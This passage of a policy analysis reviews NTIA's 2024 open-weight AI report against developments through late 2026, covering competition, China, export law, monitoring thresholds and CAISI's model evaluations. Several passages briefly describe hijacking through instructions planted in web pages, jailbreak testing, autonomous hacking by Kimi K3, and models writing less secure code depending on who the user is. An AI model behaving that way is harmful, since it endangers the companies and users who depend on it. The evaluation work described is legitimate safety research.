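NTIA's main reason for leaving out loss of control no longer applies, because the abilities it considered missing in 2024 now exist in models that anybody can download. Kimi K3 carried out a complex, 32-step attack without human help, but it was following instructions, so this does not show that a model would evade control. Some developers assess the risk routinely. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists loss of control beside biological, chemical and cyber risks, and again rates the model's effect as "Limited".

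### Which of the 2024 findings still hold

NTIA's statements about what models could not do are now the most outdated, because the models improved quickly. Its points about factors outside the models have held up better, namely that laboratory work is difficult and that people were using image generators to abuse others.

| NTIA's finding in July 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No model gives more help with weapons than the internet does | Doubtful for the best closed models, by Anthropic's own assessment; little direct evidence for open language models |
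| Information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon | Still holds, at least for novices |
| The added cyber risk of open weights is unclear | Still holds for actual harm, but open models are now far more capable |
| Developers can prevent accidental security flaws more readily than deliberate misuse | Still holds |
| Open models have increased the risk of sexual abuse imagery | Still holds, and now extends to video |
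| AI agents cannot complete complex tasks on their own | No longer true |

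## Promoting or restricting release: competition, concentrated control and China

NTIA considered restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness, and it chose monitoring. Commenters who wanted to promote openness argued mainly that open weights keep a few companies from controlling AI, while those who wanted restrictions mainly cited security risks. Both groups cited China, but by 2026 the facts about China had changed enough that some of their arguments no longer applied.

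### Cheaper entry for small firms

NTIA compared AI models to books and television programmes, because the first copy is very expensive to make and every further copy is cheap. If training a model costs $100 million and serving a customer for a year costs $10, a developer with 1 million customers spends $110 per customer in the first year, and one with 10 million spends $20. A newcomer with few customers can't match the larger company's price without losing money, so a few firms tend to dominate markets like this.

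Published weights let a newcomer avoid the $100 million training cost. RAND told NTIA that smaller companies could then compete with large ones at adapting a model to a particular business. Engine, which represents start-ups, said its members could spend their limited money on whatever made their products distinctive. Open weights may also help communities that large AI companies neglect because serving them isn't profitable.

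Mozilla was more concerned about dependence on a single supplier. A firm that builds its product around one company's online interface may have to rebuild the product to switch suppliers, and NTIA noted that a dominant supplier could cut off a start-up that threatened it. A firm that has downloaded a model can keep it indefinitely and move it between cloud providers.

In June 2026, users of two closed models suddenly lost access to them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that required Anthropic to have a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The security company Corgea reports that the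 government lifted the controls three weeks later. An open-weight model running on a business's own computers would have kept working. But the episode shows why a government might prefer closed models, since a directive to one company was enough to stop everyone's use.

### Where control stays concentrated

NTIA accepted that open weights could make the market for AI applications more competitive. It doubted that they would much affect competition among the companies that train the most advanced models, because training still takes enormous resources. In January 2023, a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, for a national AI research resource. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, about sixteen times that annual amount. It planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, when leading universities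 had hundreds.

A start-up that builds on Llama therefore still depends on Meta to train the next version. Bommasani and colleagues, the Stanford and Princeton researchers, told NTIA that open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised hardware. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its co-signers pointed out that the large cloud companies did not have to host open models and could favour their own. These companies can also profit from open models. When Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, began offering Llama 2 to its cloud customers, a spokesperson said that giving developers a choice of models would help keep Microsoft the "go-to cloud platform for AI work".

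NTIA warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was, with many visible firms but only a few controlling the computers and expert staff. A large developer may give a model away to make its own technology the standard, or to benefit from improvements that outsiders make for free. The ACLU's group feared that such a company might later stop publishing, once it had these benefits and smaller developers couldn't afford to replace it.

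Free models might also discourage investment in better ones. When many companies host the same open model, competition pushes the price close to the cost of computing, which is $10 in the example above, leaving nothing to pay for training. An article from Georgetown's CSET, which NTIA cited, suggested that closed developers might lose revenue to open models and spend less on research. A developer that has to recover $100 million before a free equivalent appears must earn about $5.6 million a month if open models lag closed ones by 18 months, but $25 million a month if they lag by four.

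Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes the claim that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". It argues that the claim rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and proprietary models. A mix seems possible as long as enough customers will pay for proprietary models that are a few months ahead, but it gets harder to sustain as that lead shrinks.

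### One model behind many decisions

Commenters also hoped that open weights would prevent "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so make the same mistakes. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, 0.1 per cent of those applicants are rejected by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the banks all use the same model in the same way, the figure is 10 per cent. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz added that a security breach in a widely used closed model could have effects throughout the economy.

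A wider choice of models helps only if people choose different ones. NTIA pointed out that a popular enough open model could create a monoculture of its own. Fine-tuned copies differ somewhat but may keep flaws from the original.

### Research and audits

The case for openness is stronger in research. Researchers who have a model's weights can trace its calculations, change them and see what happens, which they can't do if they can only send a closed model questions and read its answers. CDT told NTIA that researchers had used Mistral 7B's weights to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. EleutherAI quoted Google researchers who had studied how models memorise and repeat passages of their training data, and who wrote that their work would not have been possible without EleutherAI's public models and dataset. This is better evidence than a university's complaint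 about cost would be, because Google could train its own models.

NTIA also thought outside auditors could use the weights to check a developer's safety claims. It considered weights necessary for most useful testing, but not sufficient for the most thorough kind.

RAND and Anthony Barrett, in separate comments, thought researchers could get many of these benefits through protected access, without general publication. This would work for a planned audit by a few approved experts, but less well for researchers whom the developer has no reason to approve or whose questions it doesn't want asked. CSET also noted that most biological design tools come from academic laboratories, many of which lack the time and money to run an online service. If the government forbade them to publish weights, some would probably share nothing.

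### The forms a restriction could take

"Restricting open weights" can mean several things, and most of them would end open release for the models they cover. These are the main forms on NTIA's list:

| Form | What it involves | Could the public still download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The government prohibits wide distribution | No |
| Export control | Developers need permission to send weights abroad | In practice no, because foreigners can use a public download |
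| Licensing | Only firms with a licence may receive the weights | No |
| Structured access | Rules determine who may run, fine-tune or build on the model | No |
| Staged release | The developer widens access step by step | Possibly, at the last step |
| Review of licence terms | An agency approves the developer's terms before release | Yes, on the approved terms |

Staged release could be a compromise between publishing weights and withholding them. Barrett wanted developers to offer a model through a controlled service first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over a sufficient period. But the controlled stage tests the model with its safeguards in place, so six months without problems would be good evidence about the hosted service and weaker evidence about a model whose users can remove the safeguards. The developer would also need to test the model without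 them.

Structured access lets the developer keep more control. RAND said the most common method was an online interface, as with closed models. But customers then have to send their data to the developer, and they lose the independence that Mozilla wanted for them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The principle is sensible, but it would need better assessments than most open models received in the two years after NTIA's inquiry.

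According to NTIA, supporters of restriction mainly hoped to keep capable models away from hostile states and from people who might build weapons. The Johns Hopkins center didn't ask for export controls in 2024, but it considered the risks from biologically capable models grave enough for the government to prepare such controls in advance. NTIA expected broad restrictions to slow safety research and drive investment and talent abroad. It thought that narrow restrictions, such as those on models trained on certain biological data, would have smaller drawbacks. It also noted that the risks would remain if other countries able to build such models didn't restrict them too.

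### China in the arguments of 2024

In 2024 many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. NTIA inferred that "countries of concern", a term that includes China, could use these models instead of training their own and spend the money saved on products, talent or military research. They could also undermine the purpose of American controls on advanced chips, which is to limit how much computing power such countries have for training, because a downloaded model is already trained. They would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than to train it.

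Withers (2024) offered the most concrete evidence in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written on behalf of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Withers wrote that leading Chinese laboratories had applied the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own, with similar performance. This shows that Chinese developers learned from an open release, but not that they needed the weights, because Meta had also described the architecture and much of the training process in research papers. A rule against publishing weights would have left those papers available unless it also covered them, which would have restricted ordinary science.

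Supporters of openness drew the opposite conclusion from the popularity of American models abroad. They argued that foreign companies and governments might not build their own models or adopt a rival's if they could download good American ones. NTIA thought this would help the United States set international norms and strengthen ties with economies that supported open models, including South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland. But it added that applications built on American weights would not necessarily preserve democratic values.

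Both arguments could be right, because the same release can help a Chinese laboratory and win customers in Poland. NTIA could not say which effect is larger. It described the added risk to military research as unknown and dependent on the country. RAND usefully suggested asking which foreign actors could recreate an equally capable model. Withholding the weights gains little if a country can soon build such a model itself.

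In 2024, some observers already thought the United States was losing the competition. In June, CNAS (2024) carried a commentary from the journal Just Security saying that Chinese start-ups had begun to "win the open source AI race" and warning of a future that embodied China's techno-authoritarian values.

### When the best open models became Chinese

Hedlin notes that by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a world in which American models are closed and Chinese ones are open.

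Better Chinese open models weakened the main China argument for restriction. A Chinese laboratory that can use them has less to gain from American weights, so stopping American releases would deny it little. Just Security argued in August 2026 that ending American open-weight development probably couldn't slow Chinese progress and would steer other countries towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train their own models, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones.

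It also undermined the argument, common among commenters in 2024, that restricting American open models would hand the world market to rivals. The government didn't restrict them, and Chinese developers took the lead anyway. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* blames the irregularity of American releases, which are voluntary and so hard for other developers to plan around. The leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Anyone who considers American leadership in open models important therefore has to give these companies a reason to publish, as well as oppose bans.

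In 2024 NTIA asked what rivals could learn from published American weights. In 2026 the complaint was that Chinese developers had distilled closed American models by training on their outputs. If that is true, a rival can copy much of what a model can do even when its weights are secret.

A newer concern is American and European dependence on Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute cites tests that found Chinese models much easier to hijack than American ones, and says several write less secure code depending on who the user is. In a hijacking, an outsider slips instructions to the model, for example through a web page it reads, so the victim is often the company using the model. These problems are among the accidental harms that CISA had distinguished from misuse. They give a bank good reason to choose its model carefully, but banning Chinese models from banks would not stop criminals from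 using them.

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares the Chinese strategy of giving weights away, selling the services around them and profiting from the dependence with that of the telecommunications company Huawei. The comparison fits cloud services, support and future versions better than the model itself, because a customer can run downloaded weights on American computers and the developer can't switch them off. The Centre for Future Generations nevertheless warns Europe that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

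### Whether the Constitution protects published weights

Several commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, might prevent the government from banning open weights. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require people to get permission before they publish. CDT, Mozilla and the Abundance Institute argued that sharing weights was, or could be, protected speech, citing court cases about encryption software.

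In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a national security matter and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program and sued. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and too few procedural limits. The full court then withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. The panel's ruling is well known, but it is not binding precedent.

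Two firmer precedents are less favourable to publishers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it told courts to consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

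Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, which people write and read. An algorithm produces weights, and nobody can read billions of them. The Abundance Institute compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and argued that they "communicate information to a computer". The comparison is fair but risky for the institute's case, because the *Bernstein* panel limited its ruling to source code. A better argument might be that researchers publish weights to communicate with colleagues, who can then check and extend their results. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in April 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

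NTIA took no firm position, but it thought that restrictions based on something non-expressive, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than restrictions based on expression. By that reasoning, a ban on models that can break into networks would be easier to defend than a ban on models that write political propaganda. The form of the restriction would also matter, because requiring an official to approve every release, with no clear criteria or deadline, would repeat the features the *Bernstein* panel objected to.

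### Whether export law reaches them

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, generally don't apply to published software and technology, including published model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration kept this exclusion when it introduced the first export controls on model weights. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

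According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required authorisation to export their weights to a broad set of countries. Companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception, but not for exports to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad with advanced chips made using American technology.

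Open models affected even the treatment of closed ones. Another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, explained in *The Parting Blow* that the rule exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. It also exempted models derived from open weights, unless the additional training exceeded whichever was higher: 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. Suppose that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations:

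- A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would be exempt, although it is above the original threshold.
- A closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would need authorisation or an exception.
- A developer could add up to 5 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model before the result came under control (25 per cent of 2 × 10^26).

The threshold could thus rise whenever anyone, including a Chinese company, published a larger model. This makes sense if the aim is to withhold what rivals don't already have, but it does nothing about the total danger from models in circulation. The moving baseline for marginal risk has the same weakness. Oddly, the rule also let American developers remove a controlled model from its scope by publishing the weights.

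The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, shortly before companies had to comply with most of it. The general exclusion for published material remained. Because that exclusion is in the bureau's own regulations, the bureau could try to narrow it, but publishers would probably revive the First Amendment argument. An article in Just Security points out that export controls would require developers to check who their users were, which is incompatible with open access. It recommends assessing models one by one and notes that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States.

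Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they apply at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Before publication, officials can control the chips that a foreign laboratory needs for training, and perhaps its access to the American models it might imitate. The June 2026 directive tried to treat access to a hosted model as an export, which stretches the word considerably, because the weights stay on the developer's computers and only the answers leave. If the interpretation holds, the government would have more power over a closed model than over an open one that anyone can download.

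Export controls mainly govern what leaves the country, so stopping Americans from using Chinese weights would require a different legal power. The government would need something like its authority over foreign technology in American supply chains, which the Commerce Department used in 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A ban on weights would be harder to enforce, because anyone can copy the file, whereas Kaspersky sold its software and sent out updates. NTIA had warned, with other countries in mind, that a country with strict rules would have to block foreign websites that host open models. The United States would have to do the same if it banned Chinese weights.

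### From the AI Action Plan to the proposals of late 2026

The Trump administration moved from tolerating openness to promoting it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House left the decision to publish weights to developers but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It wanted start-ups and academics to have better access to computing power, and asked NTIA to bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. It added that open models could become global standards and so had geostrategic value. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that governments were promoting openness while leaving its risks largely unaddressed.

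The plan's measures on computing power respond to NTIA's point that weights alone don't spread the ability to train models. The plan also supports small businesses in adopting open models, but the government can't assume they will choose American ones. *Our position on open-weights models*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), mentions reports that by July 2026 some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open weights. Tech Policy Press reports that officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models.

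Technology companies responded with a public letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Sharma lists Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others as signatories. They argued that people would judge American leadership by whether the country built a strong open ecosystem, not by a single frontier model. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. NVIDIA sells the chips they run on, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. This makes the number of signatures weaker evidence for the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

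Some people had accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression, and argued that this danger does not depend on whether the government publishes its weights or whether American businesses use them. This argument separates how powerful China's models are from who can download them, two questions that the 2024 debate had often treated as one. A ban on Chinese weights would address only the second question.

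Tech Policy Press agreed with the letter that a ban was a terrible idea, but argued that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce significant and foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

In October 2026 the leading laboratories were asking Congress for an antitrust "safe harbor", a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. That month the Manhattan Institute proposed requiring companies that used it to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute expects regular American releases to compete with Chinese models, which it says win today largely on price.

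The proposal addresses the unpredictability of American releases, but the timing would be difficult. If laboratories publish only models that are well over a year old, few people will prefer them to Chinese models that trail the best closed ones by a few months. Models that match the best Chinese ones would add little risk, but the evaluators would have to be willing to reject better ones. The safe harbour also lets companies that already dominate the market cooperate more closely. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent that, so Congress would have to limit the protection strictly to security.

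China's policy may change before the United States settles on one. In July 2026 the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and sharing, which some observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these with openness. In October, according to CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Beijing announced draft export controls that signalled a possible move away from openness. If China did restrict releases, companies could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded but might get no better ones. That would strengthen the case for building American alternatives and weaken the claim that an American restriction must fail because China will always release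 equivalent models.

In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that had commented to NTIA as BSA, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that companies in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Commenters had promised the same savings in 2024, but in 2026 much of them came from Chinese models.

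## Monitoring with thresholds: NTIA's recommendation and its record

In July 2024, NTIA advised against restricting open weights at that time but did not rule out future restrictions, because the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient to settle whether they were appropriate or ever would be. The *Recommendations* chapter of its report also explains how the government should prepare for models that might need different treatment.

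The advice was therefore conditional. The government would have to keep measuring what models could do and decide beforehand which results would change its policy. NTIA called this active monitoring, which would be hard to distinguish from doing nothing if the government set no thresholds.

### Collect, compare, act

The first step was to collect evidence, partly through audits of advanced closed models. NTIA wanted the government to encourage these audits, compel them where the law allowed, and standardise them. It also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, with the results made public as far as possible.

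For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would keep a file with three entries:

- One or more leading indicators, which are measurements that warn of a risk before open models pose it.
- A threshold for each indicator.
- A set of possible responses.

An indicator could be technical, such as how well AI agents can manipulate the world around them or how often a model makes things up. It could also be social, such as how many people use a system or how easily they can buy certain materials.

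Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds and track how far open models lagged behind closed ones. NTIA wanted the government to hire lawyers, social scientists and foreign policy analysts as well as engineers for this work, because benchmark scores do not show how a model will affect elections or labour markets.

The last step was to act, but an indicator reaching its threshold would only require officials to consider a response. NTIA wanted them to intervene when the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits, but it did not define "substantially". It also told them to take full account of the benefits when they set the thresholds, so the benefits count at both stages. Suppose officials value the benefits of a kind of model at 50 on some scale, and set the threshold where the risks also reach 50. If "substantially" means by half, they would not restrict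 anything until the risks reached 75.

The strongest response on NTIA's list was to bar all public access to a model, including through a hosted service. The government could also require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA thought existing export law might authorize some of these measures, but did not examine the legal question in detail. Many of its other suggestions did not restrict the weights, such as better filters for phishing emails, tighter access to datasets about chemical and biological weapons, and support for people harmed by AI-generated material.

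### The weapons grid

The report's appendix contains a worked example in which somebody uses a model to make a weapon. A grid sets out the possibilities by who could make the weapon and where the materials come from.

One cell describes a person with a specialised master's degree who can buy the materials without restriction from a specialty supplier. If officials concluded that this person could now make the weapon, they could limit access to either the models or the materials. An attacker needs both knowledge and materials, so removing either prevents the attack.

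If the weapon once required a doctorate, which 20,000 people hold, and a model's help lowers the requirement to a master's degree, which 200,000 hold, the number of people able to make it grows tenfold. A control on the materials that stopped nine in ten of these people would bring the number back to 20,000. It would also work against people who had never used an AI model, and would keep working after the weights were public. But it would burden every legitimate laboratory that buys the same materials. The grid includes both options, and officials must choose between them.

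They would also have to find out which cell matches the real world. The best method is a controlled trial, but Hong and colleagues tested only novices, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of person in NTIA's example.

Even if officials knew a person's degree and supplier, they would still have to compare open models with closed ones to determine how much of the danger comes from open weights.

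### What the case for waiting assumes

NTIA's argument for monitoring without restricting depends on five premises:

- The evidence in 2024 was too thin to justify a restriction.
- A restriction would cut off evidence that the government needed.
- Closed models show dangerous capabilities before open models have them.
- This warning comes early enough for the government to act.
- The government is able to act.

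The evidence was thin for weapons and cyberattacks but not for sexual abuse imagery, which a restriction on large models would have done little to stop. Whether evidence is "sufficient" also depends on how much proof is required and who must provide it. MIRI put the burden of proof on developers, so it could have accepted every fact in the report and still rejected the conclusion.

NTIA's claim that a ban would limit what researchers and regulators could learn is only partly convincing. Some research does require the weights, such as the work on memorisation with EleutherAI's models. But much of the best evidence on misuse since 2024 has come from closed models, including the laboratory trial, and a ban on new releases would have left Llama 2 and Mixtral available for study. The loss of evidence is a good reason not to ban open release in general, but a weak reason not to delay one unusually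 capable model. The government can also lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but it cannot undo a release. NTIA wrote that its recommendation preserved the option to restrict, but this was true only for future models.

Closed models have given warning of what general-purpose open models would later do, but they may give none about specialised tools such as Evo. The warning is also short. For hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, less than the nine months that NTIA's inquiry took. Officials could compensate by setting the threshold below the level that actually worries them. Suppose they want to act before open models can carry out hacking tasks that take a human expert 20 hours. If open models lag by four months and the government needs nine, the alarm has to go off five months before closed models reach 20 hours. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI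 estimated for such tasks, closed models would then be able to complete tasks of

20 ÷ 2^(5/4.7) ≈ 9.6 hours.

The threshold should therefore be about 10 hours. At that threshold, officials would have to prepare a restriction before any model, open or closed, had shown the dangerous ability, even though progress might stall before one did. NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before the government restricted access, which makes such early action hard to justify.

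NTIA conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to act, and made building that capacity a large part of its recommendation. The policy could therefore work only if later officials built it. The recommendation is still coherent, since a government that cannot monitor models would probably enforce a ban on them badly too.

### The reception, and the end of the Biden order

Supporters of open release, such as Public Knowledge, liked the report. Organisations that feared open models, such as the Center for AI Policy, got much less than they had asked for, because NTIA offered only to keep restrictions as a future option. The later criticism of rising baselines also applies to NTIA's thresholds if officials measure them relative to the latest open model.

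Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA's report. The order had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, by the law firm Linklaters. NTIA had counted these requirements as part of the government's progress in collecting evidence. In an endnote, it cited the section that let the government obtain developers' results from red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

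The revocation therefore removed an important source of compulsory evidence. The revoked order had also supplied the legal definition of a dual-use foundation model, around which NTIA had organised its inquiry, and launched the government's AI hiring drive, which NTIA had wanted to continue. The new administration could still have adopted NTIA's thresholds, which did not depend on the order, but it had no obligation to.

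### From the safety institute to CAISI

NTIA had expected the AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, which the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page calls "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI would also look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

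This list is narrower than NTIA's, which included racial bias and risks that officials thought unlikely. The word "demonstrable" also fits awkwardly with leading indicators, which are meant to warn of a harm before it happens. In practice, CAISI seems to have read the word loosely, since it measured what models could do in tests rather than waiting for somebody to use them in an attack.

CAISI relied on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models and could not compel a company that refused. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements provided some of the evidence NTIA had wanted.

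### How CAISI tested Chinese open models

NTIA recommended that the government regularly compare open and closed models, and the closest the government has come is CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced an early one in 2025, in which DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

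Kimi K2 Thinking came next. Moonshot AI released it on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. On two tests of hacking ability, the success rates in per cent were:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss (open, from OpenAI) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 50.5 | 40.0 |
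| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 36.7 | 40.0 |

The "modest improvement" that CAISI saw over DeepSeek V3.1 is a fair average of a gain of almost 14 points on one test and no gain on the other. The best open model also depended on the test, since gpt-oss was ahead of Kimi on Cybench and behind it on CVE-Bench. A threshold of 45 per cent would have flagged gpt-oss on Cybench and Kimi on CVE-Bench.

CAISI also counted downloads, the kind of social indicator NTIA had in mind. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Evidently, a capable model is not always widely adopted. Low adoption is reassuring about accidental harms, which grow with the number of users, but less reassuring about misuse, because a competent attacker needs only one copy.

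In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed up to then, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. GLM-5.2 from Z.ai followed in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method in more detail. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own rented servers. It reached the closed models through their developers' online services, with the external safeguards switched off. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

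| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
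| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test no longer works as an indicator, because every model gets nearly everything right. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points on one software test, SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, but by more than 36 points on the other, PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The two tests measure different skills, but the difference in results is another reason to prefer private tests for setting thresholds.

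To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task 20 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 4), the stronger model solves it about 71 per cent of the time (odds of 10 to 4). With these ability estimates, CAISI could find the closed model with about the same ability as GLM-5.2 and compare their release dates. The gap between those dates is in effect the policymaking runway that NTIA had asked the government to measure.

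CAISI tested the safeguards separately. It gave GLM-5.2 thirty plainly malicious requests, with and without publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering), and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated criminal purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. None of the published hijacking attacks CAISI tried took control of GLM-5.2, so Chinese models are not uniformly easy to hijack. However, automated attacks tailored to each model succeeded against it sooner than against American closed models.

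For open weights, the refusal results matter less than the capability scores. CAISI described the refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, but it did not test a version with the refusals removed. This is a gap in the test design, though probably a small one for hacking, since the model already complied with requests to build exploits.

Small differences in test setup can also change whether a model crosses a threshold. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment, with a standard error of 0.9, and 24 per cent in the later joint assessment with the British institute. It would have exceeded a 23 per cent threshold only in the joint assessment. A usable threshold would therefore have to specify the test procedure as well as the score.

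The evaluations also came after release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became publicly available, and published the assessment on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking appeared 36 days after the model's release. The results came too late to prevent these releases, though they could help officials prepare for later ones. CAISI could hardly have tested the models earlier, because their Chinese developers had no obligation to give an American agency early access.

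### The dispute over publishing the results

In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, though it could continue testing models for the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking Cairncross and another official to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that the research helps American developers.

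The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out about two weeks later, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed, so if there was a halt, it was partial or brief. But in an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI still refused to publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese models. The letter also asked about reports that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Falls, and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements.

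The published assessments are consistent with the complaint about content. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI had found that the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The GLM-5.2 assessment has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards but none on censorship. The omission doesn't prove that anybody suppressed results, since CAISI may not have run the test.

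There are legitimate reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, and developers can train models on published test questions. But NTIA had wanted results to be public as far as possible, and outsiders can't check whether the government applies a threshold consistently if they see neither the threshold nor the scores.

### The testing plan of 2026

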